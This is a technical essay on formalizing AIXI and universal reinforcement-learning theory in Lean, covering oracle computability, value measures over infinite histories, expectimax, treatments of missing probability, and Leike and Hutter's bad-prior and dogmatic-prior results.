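A general treatment needs programs with oracles, the hierarchy for every n, and a limit lemma that holds relative to any oracle. Lean has some of this. According to *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026), Mathlib contains many-one reducibility, which is used to define "Σ₁-hard". Mathlib also defines which functions are recursive relative to an oracle, and Lu builds on this definition in a Lean project about self-improving agents.

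Lu's project proves that no program with a given oracle can solve the halting problem for programs with that oracle. It also includes a single evaluator for all its oracle programs, and proves that no program can bound the stage at which a guess that changes at most once reaches its final value. Lu lists the relativized limit lemma as still unproved. The project also lacks proofs that its oracle programs match standard oracle machines and that its different versions of the relative halting problem are equivalent.

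These gaps matter less for AIXI than one might expect, because the upper bounds for M, conditional M, normalized M and AIXI need only ordinary programs and at most three quantifiers, and the proof of the limit lemma given above uses no oracle. The relativized lemma becomes useful for the conditional version of the measure mixture, for AIXI with the older definition of value, and for theorems about every level at once.

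Coq has more work on oracles, all in the synthetic style Lauermann used for Kolmogorov complexity. The basic theory of decidable and enumerable sets takes 1,150 lines in *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (2020). *Oracle Computability and Turing Reducibility in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* (2023) adds oracle computations and cites related work on Post's theorem. *Oracle modalities* (2024) gives another synthetic definition of Turing reducibility. Like Lauermann's proofs, this work doesn't carry over directly to Lean's classical logic.

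For Isabelle, Carneiro cites a formalization of Turing machines and basic computability theory, and *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* discusses Balbach's proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, a central result about NP-completeness. Both concern machines without oracles, so they provide a starting point for the hierarchy but do not include it.

### What needs no computability theory

A formalizer can define M, the universal mixture and AIXI in Lean without knowing how uncomputable they are. Classical logic allows a one-line definition of the function that returns 1 if a program halts and 0 otherwise. The formalizer has to mark this definition "noncomputable", but the label only makes Lean skip generating executable code. It does not prove that the function is uncomputable. Even the fair-coin measure, which is computable, may need the label because its values are real numbers.

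A formalization can also define AIXI's policy without computing which actions tie, by proving that a best policy exists and using the axiom of choice to pick one. The theorems on dominance, convergence of the predictions and merging don't depend on computability either, so they can take the class of hypotheses and its weights as arguments.

Computability is needed only to prove membership in the class, for example to show that AIXI's mixture includes the environment that rewards only deviations. Later results that some reflective oracles are limit computable will need the definition by convergence, but not the rest of the hierarchy.

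## Defining AIXI's value over infinite histories

AIXI chooses the action with the highest value, and value is an expectation over everything that could happen from the present step on. A textbook can simply write this as an infinite sum. Treating it as an expectation in Lean requires fixing the types that make up a history and then constructing a probability measure on infinite histories.

### Policies and environments as kernels

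Actions and percepts come from finite sets, and r(e) is the reward in percept e. A history of length n is a sequence of n action-percept pairs. A policy π gives action a after history h with probability π(a|h), and an environment ν then gives percept e with probability ν(e|h,a). We assume for now that the percept probabilities always sum to 1, although this is false for AIXI's own mixture.

Mathlib calls such functions Markov kernels, where "Markov" means that the probabilities sum to 1. They also have to be measurable, which is automatic here because there are only finitely many histories of each length and, as Degenne notes, every function from a finite set is measurable if all subsets of that set are.

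Lean Machine Learning (LML), a library of formal definitions and proofs about learning algorithms, already has almost exactly these types. In LML's *Defining an Algorithm*, an algorithm is a family of Markov kernels from histories to actions, and an environment responds to each action with feedback. Both may be random and may depend on the entire history. If the feedback is a percept, these are the policies and environments of AIXI's theory. The only difference is that the first action has its own distribution, because the library's histories contain at least one step.

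### One measure for all lengths

The probability of a history h under π and ν, written ν^π(h), is the product of the factors π(a|h′) ν(e|h′,a) over its steps, where h′ is the history before each step. For each n, these products define a probability distribution on the histories of length n. But no finite number of steps determines whether an event such as "the reward is 1 infinitely often" occurs, so none of these distributions gives it a probability.

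The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem supplies the missing measure. Given a Markov kernel for each step, from the history so far to the next item, exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences agrees with all the finite products. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes the version now available in Lean.

The proof starts with events that depend on finitely many steps, whose probabilities are already known. A general theorem extends these probabilities to a measure if they tend to 0 along every decreasing sequence of such events with empty intersection. Suppose the events in a decreasing sequence all have probability at least some ε > 0. Then there is a first item given which they all have conditional probability at least ε, because otherwise the average over first items would fall below ε in the limit. The same argument gives a second item, then a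 third, and so on. The resulting infinite sequence of items lies in every event, so the intersection is not empty.

Most of Marion's difficulties came from types. On paper, (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are the same space, but in Lean they are different types, and a kernel defined on one can't take inputs from the other. Chaining many kernels would fill the proof with conversions. Marion instead works with kernels that take the whole trajectory up to step a and return a random trajectory up to step b, with the first a steps copied unchanged. These kernels compose without conversions. The final result is a kernel called traj, which takes a trajectory up to step a and returns a random infinite continuation.

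Marion's trajectories start with a given item at step 0, but an agent starts with no history. Since the theorem allows a different type at every step, step 0 can use a type with a single element, and the action-percept pairs can start at step 1. Johannes Hölzl's earlier version in Isabelle uses the same space at every step, so it would need a dummy pair at step 0.

### Value and the Bellman recursion

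Let γ_t ≥ 0 be the discount factor for step t, and let Γ_t be the sum of γ_t and all later factors, which is finite. After a history h of length n, the value V^π(h) is the integral of

γ_(n+1) r(e_(n+1)) + γ_(n+2) r(e_(n+2)) + …

with respect to traj started at h. The rewards are bounded, so the series converges for every infinite history and its integral is finite. Many authors also divide by Γ_(n+1) to keep values between 0 and 1. This doesn't affect which policy is better after a given history, and leaving it out saves a case distinction when the remaining discount factors are all 0.

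The definition of V^π(h) uses the kernel traj, which gives a distribution after each history, whatever its probability. Defining V^π(h) as a conditional expectation given h would be a mistake, because conditional expectations are only determined up to events of probability zero, and an optimal policy must act well even after histories it never reaches. Marion also proved that the expectation under traj and the conditional expectation agree almost surely, which will be useful for theorems that use martingales.

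The Bellman recursion expresses the value now through the value one step later:

V^π(h) = Σ π(a|h) Σ ν(e|h,a) ( γ_(n+1) r(e) + V^π(hae) ),

where the first sum is over actions and the second over percepts. The proof splits off the first reward and uses a short lemma of Marion's, which says that running traj from h is the same as taking some steps and then running traj from wherever they lead.

The recursion doesn't determine the value by itself. If V^π satisfies it, so does V^π + 5, because the 5 appears on both sides. A formalization that defined value as "the solution of the Bellman equation" would need an extra condition, such as requiring V(h) to always lie between 0 and Γ_(n+1) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

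### Expectimax

AIXI's formula replaces the average over actions with a maximum. Planning only up to step m, set V_m(h) = 0 for histories of length m, and for shorter ones

V_m(h) = max over a of Σ ν(e|h,a) ( γ_(n+1) r(e) + V_m(hae) ).

Written out in full, this is a maximum of a sum of maxima of sums, hence the name expectimax.

Suppose there are two steps, both with discount factor 1, and no reward afterwards. The agent can press a safe button, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or a risky one. The risky button always gives 0 in environment ν₁, which has weight 0.6, and always gives 1 in ν₂, which has weight 0.4.

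| First action and reward | Probability given the action | Weight of ν₂ afterwards | Best second action | Its expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 | Safe | 0.5 |
| Risky, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Safe | 0.5 |
| Risky, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | Risky | 1 |

Starting with the safe button is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Starting with the risky one is worth 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) + 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 1.1. The agent therefore presses the risky button first, even though its expected immediate reward is only 0.4, because it can use the result to choose its next press.

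The order of the maxima and sums matters. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, its best choice would be to press the safe button twice, for a value of 1. A policy can instead choose the second action based on the first percept. With two actions and three possible rewards there are six one-step histories, so a deterministic policy makes seven choices between two buttons, which gives 128 policies. The highest value among them is 1.1, which equals the expectimax value.

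This equality holds in general. Averaging over actions never gives more than the best action. So, working backwards from step m, no policy can expect more than V_m(h) from the rewards up to step m, and a policy that takes a maximizing action after every history achieves exactly that expected value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards after step m add at most Γ_(m+1). The supremum V*(h) of V^π(h) over all policies therefore lies between V_m(h) and V_m(h) + Γ_(m+1). Since Γ_(m+1) tends to 0 as m grows, V_m(h) converges to V*(h). With discount factors 0.9, 0.81 and so on, planning 44 steps ahead determines V*(h) to within 1% of the largest possible value.

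### An optimal policy, and ties

A supremum need not be attained, so the existence of a best policy must be proved separately. Since the maxima and sums are finite, V* also satisfies the expectimax recursion. Let π* be a policy that, after every history, takes an action attaining the maximum in that recursion, and let D(h) = V*(h) − V^π*(h) be the value it loses. Subtracting the two recursions shows that D(h) is the expected value of D one step later. Applying this k times shows that D(h) is at most Γ_(n+k+1), which tends to 0 as k grows. So D(h) = 0, and π* is optimal after every history.

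The proof assumes finitely many actions because with infinitely many the maximum may not exist, for example if action k gives reward 1 − 1/k. Bounded rewards and summable discount factors make the distant future negligible. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example without discounting, in which an agent receives a single reward, 1 − 1/t, where t is the first step at which it takes action 1. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting forever gives none, so no policy is optimal. Finite percept sets are more of a convenience, keeping the sums finite and the measurability conditions trivial.

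Wyeth and Hutter want agents with goals other than reward, so they replace the discounted sum by any continuous utility function of the history. Continuity means that what happens late enough makes arbitrarily little difference to the utility. They use a compactness argument to show that an optimal policy exists. The proof above should also work if Γ_(m+1) is replaced by the largest difference in utility between two histories that agree for m steps. That difference tends to 0 because the space of infinite histories over a finite alphabet is compact. This seems the better version to prove for a library.

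Several actions may attain the maximum. Choosing among them, even at random, changes the policy but not the value, so "the AIXI policy" is not unique without a tie-breaking rule. The axiom of choice provides one, and so does taking the first of the best actions in some fixed order. It is safer to define when a policy is optimal and prove theorems for every optimal policy. Theorems that need a particular tie-breaking rule, such as some about how uncomputable AIXI is, can then include that rule as a hypothesis.

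### When the probabilities don't add up to 1

AIXI's mixture contains environments that may stop responding, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. In the example, suppose the risky button in ν₁ returns nothing instead of a reward of 0. After the agent presses the risky button, the mixture assigns probability 0.4 to a reward of 1 and probability 0 to every other percept.

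In Mathlib, such a kernel is a finite kernel. Finite kernels can be chained for any fixed number of steps, so the products ν^π(h) are still defined. But the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem requires Markov kernels, and no measure on infinite histories could have these products as its values. The measure of the set of histories that start with h would have to equal the sum of the values for h's one-step extensions, and here that sum is smaller than ν^π(h).

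The most direct repair is to add a percept that marks the end and repeats forever, like the extra symbol already used for merging. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give this percept a reward of 0 and all the missing probability, so the new environment is a proper probability measure. They prove that every policy has the same value in it as in the original, provided the original value is computed by the Bellman recursion with the missing probability left out. In the altered example, the risky button now has value 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent presses the safe one.

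This is easy to write in Lean, where the standard type Option adds one extra element to any type. It also handles impossible histories. As explained in the section on computability, a library should define AIXI's environments by the probabilities of whole percept sequences and obtain the one-step probabilities by division. After an impossible history, this means dividing 0 by 0, which is 0 in Lean's extended nonnegative reals. All the probability is then missing, so the interaction counts as over and the kernel is still a Markov kernel. Division also removes the small deficit that the mixture has before the first step.

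Wyeth and Hutter get the same result without an extra symbol. They prove that every semimeasure whose total is 1 corresponds to exactly one probability measure P on the set of finite and infinite sequences, where P gives each finite sequence the probability that the history ends there. The extra symbol is practical because it lets us apply Marion's theorem unchanged. But a policy then has to specify actions after the end, and we have to prove a short lemma that these actions don't affect the value.

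### How the repairs change the agent

The main alternative to an end state is normalization, which rescales the percept probabilities to sum to 1. In the altered example, pressing the risky button is then certain to give a reward of 1, so pressing it twice is worth 2. The agent therefore ignores the possibility of an ending.

The older, iterative definition of value, used in the computability results, counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose the discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and an agent must choose between a single reward of 1, after which the history ends, and a reward of 0.1 at every step forever. The first option has a recursive value of 1/2, and the second has a recursive value of 0.1. But the first option's iterative value is 0, so an agent that maximizes iterative value takes the second.

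Wyeth and Hutter propose a further option, in which missing probability stands for ignorance about what comes next, not for an ending. For a function f ≥ 0, ordinary probability theory allows one to compute the expectation as the area under the curve that gives, for each b, the probability that f is at least b. The Choquet integral applies the same formula to a semimeasure:

∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity.

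This requires ν to have a value for sets of infinite histories such as "f ≥ b". Wyeth and Hutter count probability lost after a finite history x towards a set only if the set contains every infinite continuation of x. The lost probability therefore contributes the lowest utility that any continuation of x could have. They show that the integral equals the lowest expectation among all probability measures that assign every set at least the value ν assigns it, so the agent plans for the worst case.

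Their "perilous" environment, again with discount factors 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, allows a comparison of all of these. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the agent receives it.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| End state with reward 0 (recursive value) | 1 | 2/3 |
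| Iterative value | 1 | 0 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 |
| Choquet integral, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Choquet integral, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the first row and note that the Choquet value of always taking action 2 is higher than 2/3 if the possible rewards are 1 and 2. It is then 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The interaction ends at step t with probability 2^(−t), and a reward of 1 at every step from then on has value 2^(−(t−1)). The products of these two quantities, summed over all t, add 2/3 to the original 2/3.

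Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value equals the recursive one whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. This gives the familiar recursive definition a second justification. But it also means that the agent's behavior depends on which rewards the formalizer declares possible, even if the environment never gives some of them. In Lean, adding 0 to the type of rewards would turn an agent that prefers action 2 into one that prefers action 1.

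The end state has a different weakness. Subtracting a constant from every reward in the environment can change which policy is best, which never happens with ordinary probabilities. If we subtract 2 from every reward in the perilous environment, action 1 gives a reward of −1 and action 2 gives 0. Always taking action 1 is then worth −1 and always taking action 2 is worth 0, so the preference reverses, because the reward after the end stays at 0 while the others fall. Martin and colleagues prove the extreme form of this for an agent that knows its environment. If an action leads to certain and immediate death, the agent avoids it when rewards are nonnegative and some other action has positive value, and seeks it when all rewards are negative.

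They suggest that this could serve as a safety mechanism, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became able to, though they admit that such an agent would also be dangerous. The suggestion assumes that the agent's model represents being switched off as missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and nothing in the definition of the mixture requires the two to coincide. An environment in which a switched-off agent receives the same percept forever is an equally legitimate hypothesis.

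The Choquet integral doesn't have this weakness. Shifting all rewards by a constant shifts the worst continuation too, so the value of every policy changes by the same amount. After subtracting 2, the Choquet values for possible rewards 1 and 2 become −1 and −2/3, in the same order as before. An agent that maximizes the Choquet integral never strictly prefers an ending to continuing, because an ending counts as the worst continuation. The integral therefore can't represent an agent for whom death is better than some lives. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the most general utilities under the death reading are not Choquet integrals, and concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

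### What survivors learn about death

Under the death reading, AIXI also holds beliefs about its own survival, and these become too optimistic. A risky environment has a normalized version that gives the same percepts but never ends, and every step the agent survives favors the normalized version. After ten steps with a death probability of 1/2 each, the odds have moved by a factor of 1,024 towards the normalized version. Only the agent's death would move them back, and the agent can't observe its own death.

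Martin and colleagues prove that, for a computable risky environment and any fixed sequence of actions, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0. This holds only for the actions the agent takes. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about jumping and may go on believing that jumping would be fatal.

They state the theorem as convergence with probability 1 under the true environment, but a formal version would need different wording. If the probability of death is 1/2 at every step, almost no history continues forever, so a claim about almost every infinite history is vacuous. The published proof bounds the total squared error under the normalized environment, which supports the better claim that the estimate tends to 0 for almost every history drawn from that environment.

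### Which definition to formalize

The end-state measure is the best foundation for a library, because three of the four values are integrals with respect to it. They differ only in the utility they assign to a history that has ended. The recursive value assigns the sum of the rewards so far, the iterative value assigns 0, and the Choquet value assigns the lowest utility of any continuation. Making this utility an explicit argument would also prevent accidents like the one with shifted rewards.

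The construction also makes the end-state version of a mixture equal to the mixture of its components' end-state versions, because the amount of probability a mixture loses after some history is the weighted sum of the amounts its components lose. A policy's value in the mixture is therefore the weighted average of its values in the components, a fact that later theorems about AIXI use constantly. Normalization doesn't preserve this property. In the altered example, the mixture can be normalized after the risky button, but ν₁ can't, because all its percept probabilities there are 0.

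The initial recursive value can be defined without infinite histories, as the sum of γ_t r(e_t) ν^π(h) over all t and all histories h of length t, where e_t is the last percept of h. With nonnegative rewards, the sum always exists in the extended reals. This definition is enough to define AIXI and prove the expectimax theorem. The measure on infinite histories is necessary for statements about single infinite histories, such as "almost surely, the agent's value approaches the optimum", and for utilities that aren't sums.

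### What formal Markov decision processes provide

Most formal work on planning concerns Markov decision processes, or MDPs, in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. In AIXI's environments, what happens next may depend on the whole history. One can turn any such environment into an MDP by taking whole histories as states, but the resulting MDP has infinitely many states and never visits any of them twice. A library's MDP theorems can be used for AIXI only if they apply to MDPs of this kind.

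*Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean*, a library of verified algorithms, requires finitely many states and deliberately avoids Mathlib's measure theory so that its programs can run with exact fractions. It has a type of finite histories, though some proofs about counting them are incomplete. It could be useful for checking small examples such as the two-button problem, whose histories of at most two steps form a finite set.

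Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* proves that standard reinforcement learning algorithms converge when their data come from a Markov chain. Those algorithms improve their estimates by revisiting states, so the results are of little use for a process that never returns to the same state.

*TorchLean* (2026), a Lean framework mainly for neural networks, comes closer. It defines MDPs on arbitrary measurable spaces with Mathlib's kernels, so states can be histories. It relies mainly on the fact that applying the Bellman recursion to two bounded value functions shrinks the largest difference between them by a constant factor below 1. This covers AIXI with geometric discounting, once values are divided by Γ, but not every discount function in the theory. With γ_t = 1/t², the factor at step t is roughly t/(t + 1), which tends to 1, so no constant below 1 works for all steps. The argument with Γ_(m+1)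 doesn't need such a constant.

The most promising of these libraries may be one built for checking probabilistic programs. Bøving and Matheja (2026), in *Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification*, construct their probability spaces with Marion's theorem. Transitions depend only on the state, but policies, which they call schedulers, may depend on the whole path, so they build a Markov chain whose states are finite paths, as above. They report that reconciling the textbook description of events on paths with Mathlib's took substantial effort.

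Bøving and Matheja also characterize the optimal expected total cost as the least fixed point of a Bellman-style recursion. Their costs are nonnegative and may be maximized as well as minimized, and their states can be of any type. One could therefore take histories, completed with the end symbol, as states, and let the "cost" of a history be its last reward times the discount factor for that step. The maximal expected cost would then be AIXI's optimal value, and taking the least fixed point would exclude spurious solutions such as V* + 5. This would be somewhat awkward, since a scheduler would receive a list of histories where the last one already contains all the others. They cite comparable results in Isabelle, namely Hölzl's MDPs and a fixed-point theorem that Schäffeler and Abdulaziz built on them.

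For the agent, the interaction framework in Lean Machine Learning is still the better fit, because histories are its basic objects. In *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, Degenne and Rauber prove that a probability space exists for every algorithm and environment of this kind, and that the resulting distribution is unique. They also use the framework to bound how much two standard algorithms lose compared with always taking the best action in bandit problems, where the reward depends only on the current action. The existence and uniqueness results don't depend on this restriction, so they apply to any environment completed with the end symbol.

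## Bayes-optimality and the results on bad priors

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, meaning that after every history, no policy has a higher value in AIXI's own mixture ξ. Calling AIXI the most intelligent possible agent is a stronger claim, because it should hold whichever universal mixture the agent uses. Leike quotes Hutter's 2005 book, in which Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the theorems offered in support hold for every policy, depend on the choice of ξ, or don't apply to the class of all computable environments.

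### The further claims

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. "Doing well" here means having a high value before the first step. Balanced Pareto optimality weighs the environments. A policy π has it if no other policy has a higher weighted sum

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν^π, over all environments ν.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this same sum in 2007 as a measure of intelligence, which they described as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is therefore balanced Pareto optimal exactly when its Legg-Hutter intelligence is maximal.

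A policy's value in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the components, so Υ(π) is π's value in ξ, up to a constant factor if the weights sum to less than 1. AIXI maximizes this value, so it has the highest Υ. It is also Pareto optimal, because a policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one would have a higher Υ.

Every Bayes-optimal policy is maximally intelligent, but the converse is false. Leike also wrongly treats the two properties as equivalent. Suppose we change AIXI to act suboptimally after histories containing an action it never takes. Its intelligence score stays the same because those histories never occur, but the new policy is not Bayes-optimal, so a library needs both definitions.

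### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a policy σ does better than a policy π in some environment, then there is a history that both can produce, after which they choose different actions while rewards still count. Another environment returns the percepts of this history whatever the agent does, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is π's and reward 0 forever otherwise. π does better than σ in this environment, so σ does not Pareto dominate π. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because it only has to store a finite list of percepts and one action.

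An agent that always presses the button that has given the least reward is therefore Pareto optimal. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's properties, which is correct but doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

Leike's thesis extends the theorem to policies that act at random, but the printed proof has a gap. Suppose π and σ both flip a coin to choose between the left and right buttons at the first step. At the second step, π presses the same button again and σ presses the other one, so each presses left with probability 1/2. The reward in the proof's environment depends only on the action at the second step, so both policies have the same value. The proof works if the environment gives a reward only when the earlier actions also match the history.

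*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that ξ is Pareto optimal as a predictor. We learn little from this if the class contains all computable measures and we count squared errors over the first n bits. Given two predictors that make different predictions, if the first one's probabilities sum to 1, we can find a computable measure so close to its predictions that the second does worse on that measure. But Solomonoff's bound also limits the errors in prediction, while AIXI has no comparable guarantee about its rewards.

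### The dogmatic prior

Switching to another universal machine changes Solomonoff's error bound only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow any chosen deterministic, computable policy π as long as π's expected future reward stays above a small threshold ε.

The first step is to define an environment ν that punishes deviation from π. While the agent acts as π would, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does. From the agent's first action that differs from π's, ν gives reward 0 forever. Since ξ is lower semicomputable and a program can check whether each action is π's, ν is lower semicomputable too.

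Next, we move most of the weight to ν:

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps at least ε/2 times its old weight.

If the agent has followed π throughout a history h, then ν and ξ give the percepts in h the same probability, so the data don't change the odds between them. After h, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε), however long h is.

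Finally, we compare the next actions, with values divided by the remaining discount so that they lie between 0 and 1. An agent that keeps following π gets the same value, V_ξ^π(h), in ν and in ξ. An agent that deviates gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ. If V_ξ^π(h) > ε, then

value of deviating ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε < V_ξ^π(h) ≤ value of π's action,

so π's action is the only optimal one.

For example, let ε = 0.01, let π always press the left button, and suppose that after some history the expected return under ξ is 0.1 for pressing left forever and 0.9 for switching to the right.

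| Plan | Value in ν (weight 0.990) | Value in ξ (weight 0.0099) | Value in ξ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Press right, then continue optimally | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0089 |

AIXI would press right with ξ, but with ξ′ pressing left looks about 11 times better. A single positive reward after pressing right would refute ν, but AIXI never presses right, so it never sees one.

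The same change hardly affects prediction. Every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its weight, so if the percepts are bits, Solomonoff's bound on the total expected squared error rises by at most ½ ln 200, or about 2.65. AIXI can ignore the better button while predicting the results of its own actions almost as well as before.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents that care only about the first m steps. With two actions, coded as 0 and 1, it draws a random string of m bits and flips the agent's k-th action whenever the k-th bit is 1, before passing the action to the original mixture. The first m percepts then don't depend on the agent's actions, so every policy is optimal. The new mixture is universal because the string of m zeros, which leaves every action unchanged, has probability 2^(−m).

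### Intelligence relative to a machine

For a small enough ε, AIXI with ξ′ copies π for the first k steps in every environment, computable or not. Its value then differs from π's by at most the share of the total discount that falls after step k. With discount factors 0.9, 0.81 and so on, k = 44 is again enough to keep this difference within 1%.

This requires a very low threshold, because ε must lie below V_ξ^π(h) for every history h of up to 43 steps that π can produce. Each of these values is positive because ξ contains an environment that replays the percepts of h and then gives reward 1 forever. But with two possible percepts, describing such an environment may take 43 bits plus a constant, so the guaranteed value is only about 2^(−43) times a constant. Forcing AIXI to imitate π in every environment therefore requires a much more extreme prior than the two-button example does.

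This makes the intelligence measure relative. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum under ξ, and a dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy it. We can also leave AIXI unchanged and change the measure, giving weight 1 − ε to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to show that any computable policy can come within ε of the top score under some measure. A simpler proof, which covers all policies, gives weight 1 − ε to an environment that always gives reward 1.

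A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing even in a simple task. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Random guessing earns 1/2 per bit on average, but a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy π that gets only every third bit right and so earns 1/3. Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI that looks only one step ahead does learn to predict well. On steps where π is known to fail, following π is worth almost nothing to such an agent, so the threat of punishment for deviating does not deter it.

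So AIXI has the highest intelligence only when the measure uses AIXI's own ξ. AIXI Labs' description of AIXI as the maximum theoretical limit of AI capabilities needs this qualification.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the environments' weights. Accepting Occam's razor doesn't remove the problem with AIXI, because one still has to choose a language for measuring simplicity.

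### Natural machines and forced learning

One reply is that nobody would choose such a contrived prior. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural and hope that their examples will help define a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the stationary distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, using only a few extra bits, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone then has to choose the reference machine.

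Requiring machines to simulate each other with short prefixes also excludes less than one might hope. For ε = 1/64, a dogmatic machine can run the original machine's programs with a seven-bit prefix. The number of bits the original machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one depends mainly on the complexity of the original machine and of π, and a policy like "always press left" is very simple. Simulating one ordinary programming language in another probably takes far more than seven bits.

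Symmetry is a more principled requirement. Legg and Joel Veness proposed a symmetric prior under which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. One way to get this is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. This blocks the simplest dogmatic prior, because deviation is now as likely to lead to reward 1 forever as to reward 0. But an environment that punishes deviation if past rewards average more than 1/2, and rewards deviation if they average less, is its own mirror image. A symmetric prior can therefore still keep AIXI following any policy whose rewards have averaged more than 1/2 so far.

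A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum post about these results, argues that there is no single correct prior and proposes a "pure learning" phase instead. An operator would override the agent's controls and force it to try various outputs, so that it learns that deviation isn't punished. This works against the environment ν above, but no phase of fixed length works against every prior. For a phase of T steps, ν can be changed to copy ξ for the first T steps whatever the agent does and punish deviations from π only afterwards, and the inequality still holds. Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration that continues for as long as the agent runs, and some agents of this kind have guarantees that don't depend on the prior.

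### Negative results as tests of definitions

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) relies on human experts to judge whether a formal statement captures the intended one. Theorems with short proofs can help them, because a wrong definition often makes such a theorem false or unprovable. Leike and Hutter's results are well suited to this because, once a library has defined value and mixtures, their proofs need only reweighting, a few inequalities and one computability argument.

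The dogmatic prior first tests whether an environment is defined correctly. The odds between ν and ξ stay fixed only because both take the agent's actions as inputs. If environments also predicted actions, each action would be evidence about which environment is true, and the odds could shift.

It also tests which probabilities have to be lower semicomputable. The 2015 proof needs ξ to be an environment because ν copies ξ, so it fails if the library requires lower semicomputability for the probabilities of the next percept instead of those of whole percept sequences. The proof in Leike's thesis avoids this by building a punishing version of each environment and mixing these versions. It works for any countable class that contains the punishing versions of all its members. The printed formula for the new weights needs a correction, because two environments that differ only after deviations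 from π have the same punishing version, which should receive weight from both. Summing over indices instead of environments fixes this.

The library's definition of "universal" has to allow any positive weights or any universal machine. If it fixes one machine and allows only the weights 2^(−K(ν)), ξ′ doesn't count as universal and the theorem can't be stated. If the definition allows any universal machine, ξ′ can be obtained by building a new machine from the old one. When the input starts with 0, the new machine runs the old one but switches to reward 0 once the agent deviates from π. When the input starts with 1 followed by six 0s, it runs the old one unchanged. These prefixes give the weights 1/2 and 1/128 that the formula requires for ε = 1/64.

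Proving the dogmatic prior theorem would not reveal a faulty definition that made ξ zero everywhere, because V_ξ^π(h) would then never exceed ε and the theorem would hold vacuously. The corollary that AIXI can copy π for k steps does not assume that V_ξ^π(h) exceeds ε, and its proof requires V_ξ^π(h) to be positive, so the proof would fail under the faulty definition. A library should therefore include both results.

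A sensible order would be:

| Statement | Main ingredient | Easily missed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal Υ implies Pareto optimality | Value is linear in the environment | Every weight is positive |
| Every policy is Pareto optimal | One environment with a finite description | Rewards 0 and 1 are both possible |
| qξ + q′ρ is universal | Reweighting | q > 0, and ρ is in the class |
| The odds of ν to ξ stay fixed along π | ν and ξ agree on π's histories | Actions are inputs |
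| Dogmatic prior | The two statements above | π is deterministic and computable |
| AIXI can copy π for k steps | V_ξ^π(h) > 0 | Finitely many percepts, and rewards still count at step k |

Some published versions omit or misstate such hypotheses. Leike's thesis states the last result for every computable policy, including random ones. Suppose π chooses its first action by a coin flip, and the environment gives reward 1 forever after one choice and 0 forever after the other. Then π has value 1/2, but a deterministic optimal policy, which always exists, has value 0 or 1. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter claim that π's action is the only optimal one after histories of length up to m. No reward counts after step m, so all actions are tied at length m and the claim holds only for shorter histories.

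The theorem compares the threshold ε with π's expected value under ξ, which may be far below π's expected value in the true environment. Because ε is a fraction of the best possible remaining reward, a library that doesn't divide values by the remaining discount has to multiply ε by it.

Leike and Hutter prove that value is linear by "induction from infinity", deriving the claim at each step from the claim at the next, so the induction has no base case. A formal proof can instead start from a finite horizon and take the limit, or use the fact that completing a mixture with an end state gives the mixture of the completed environments.

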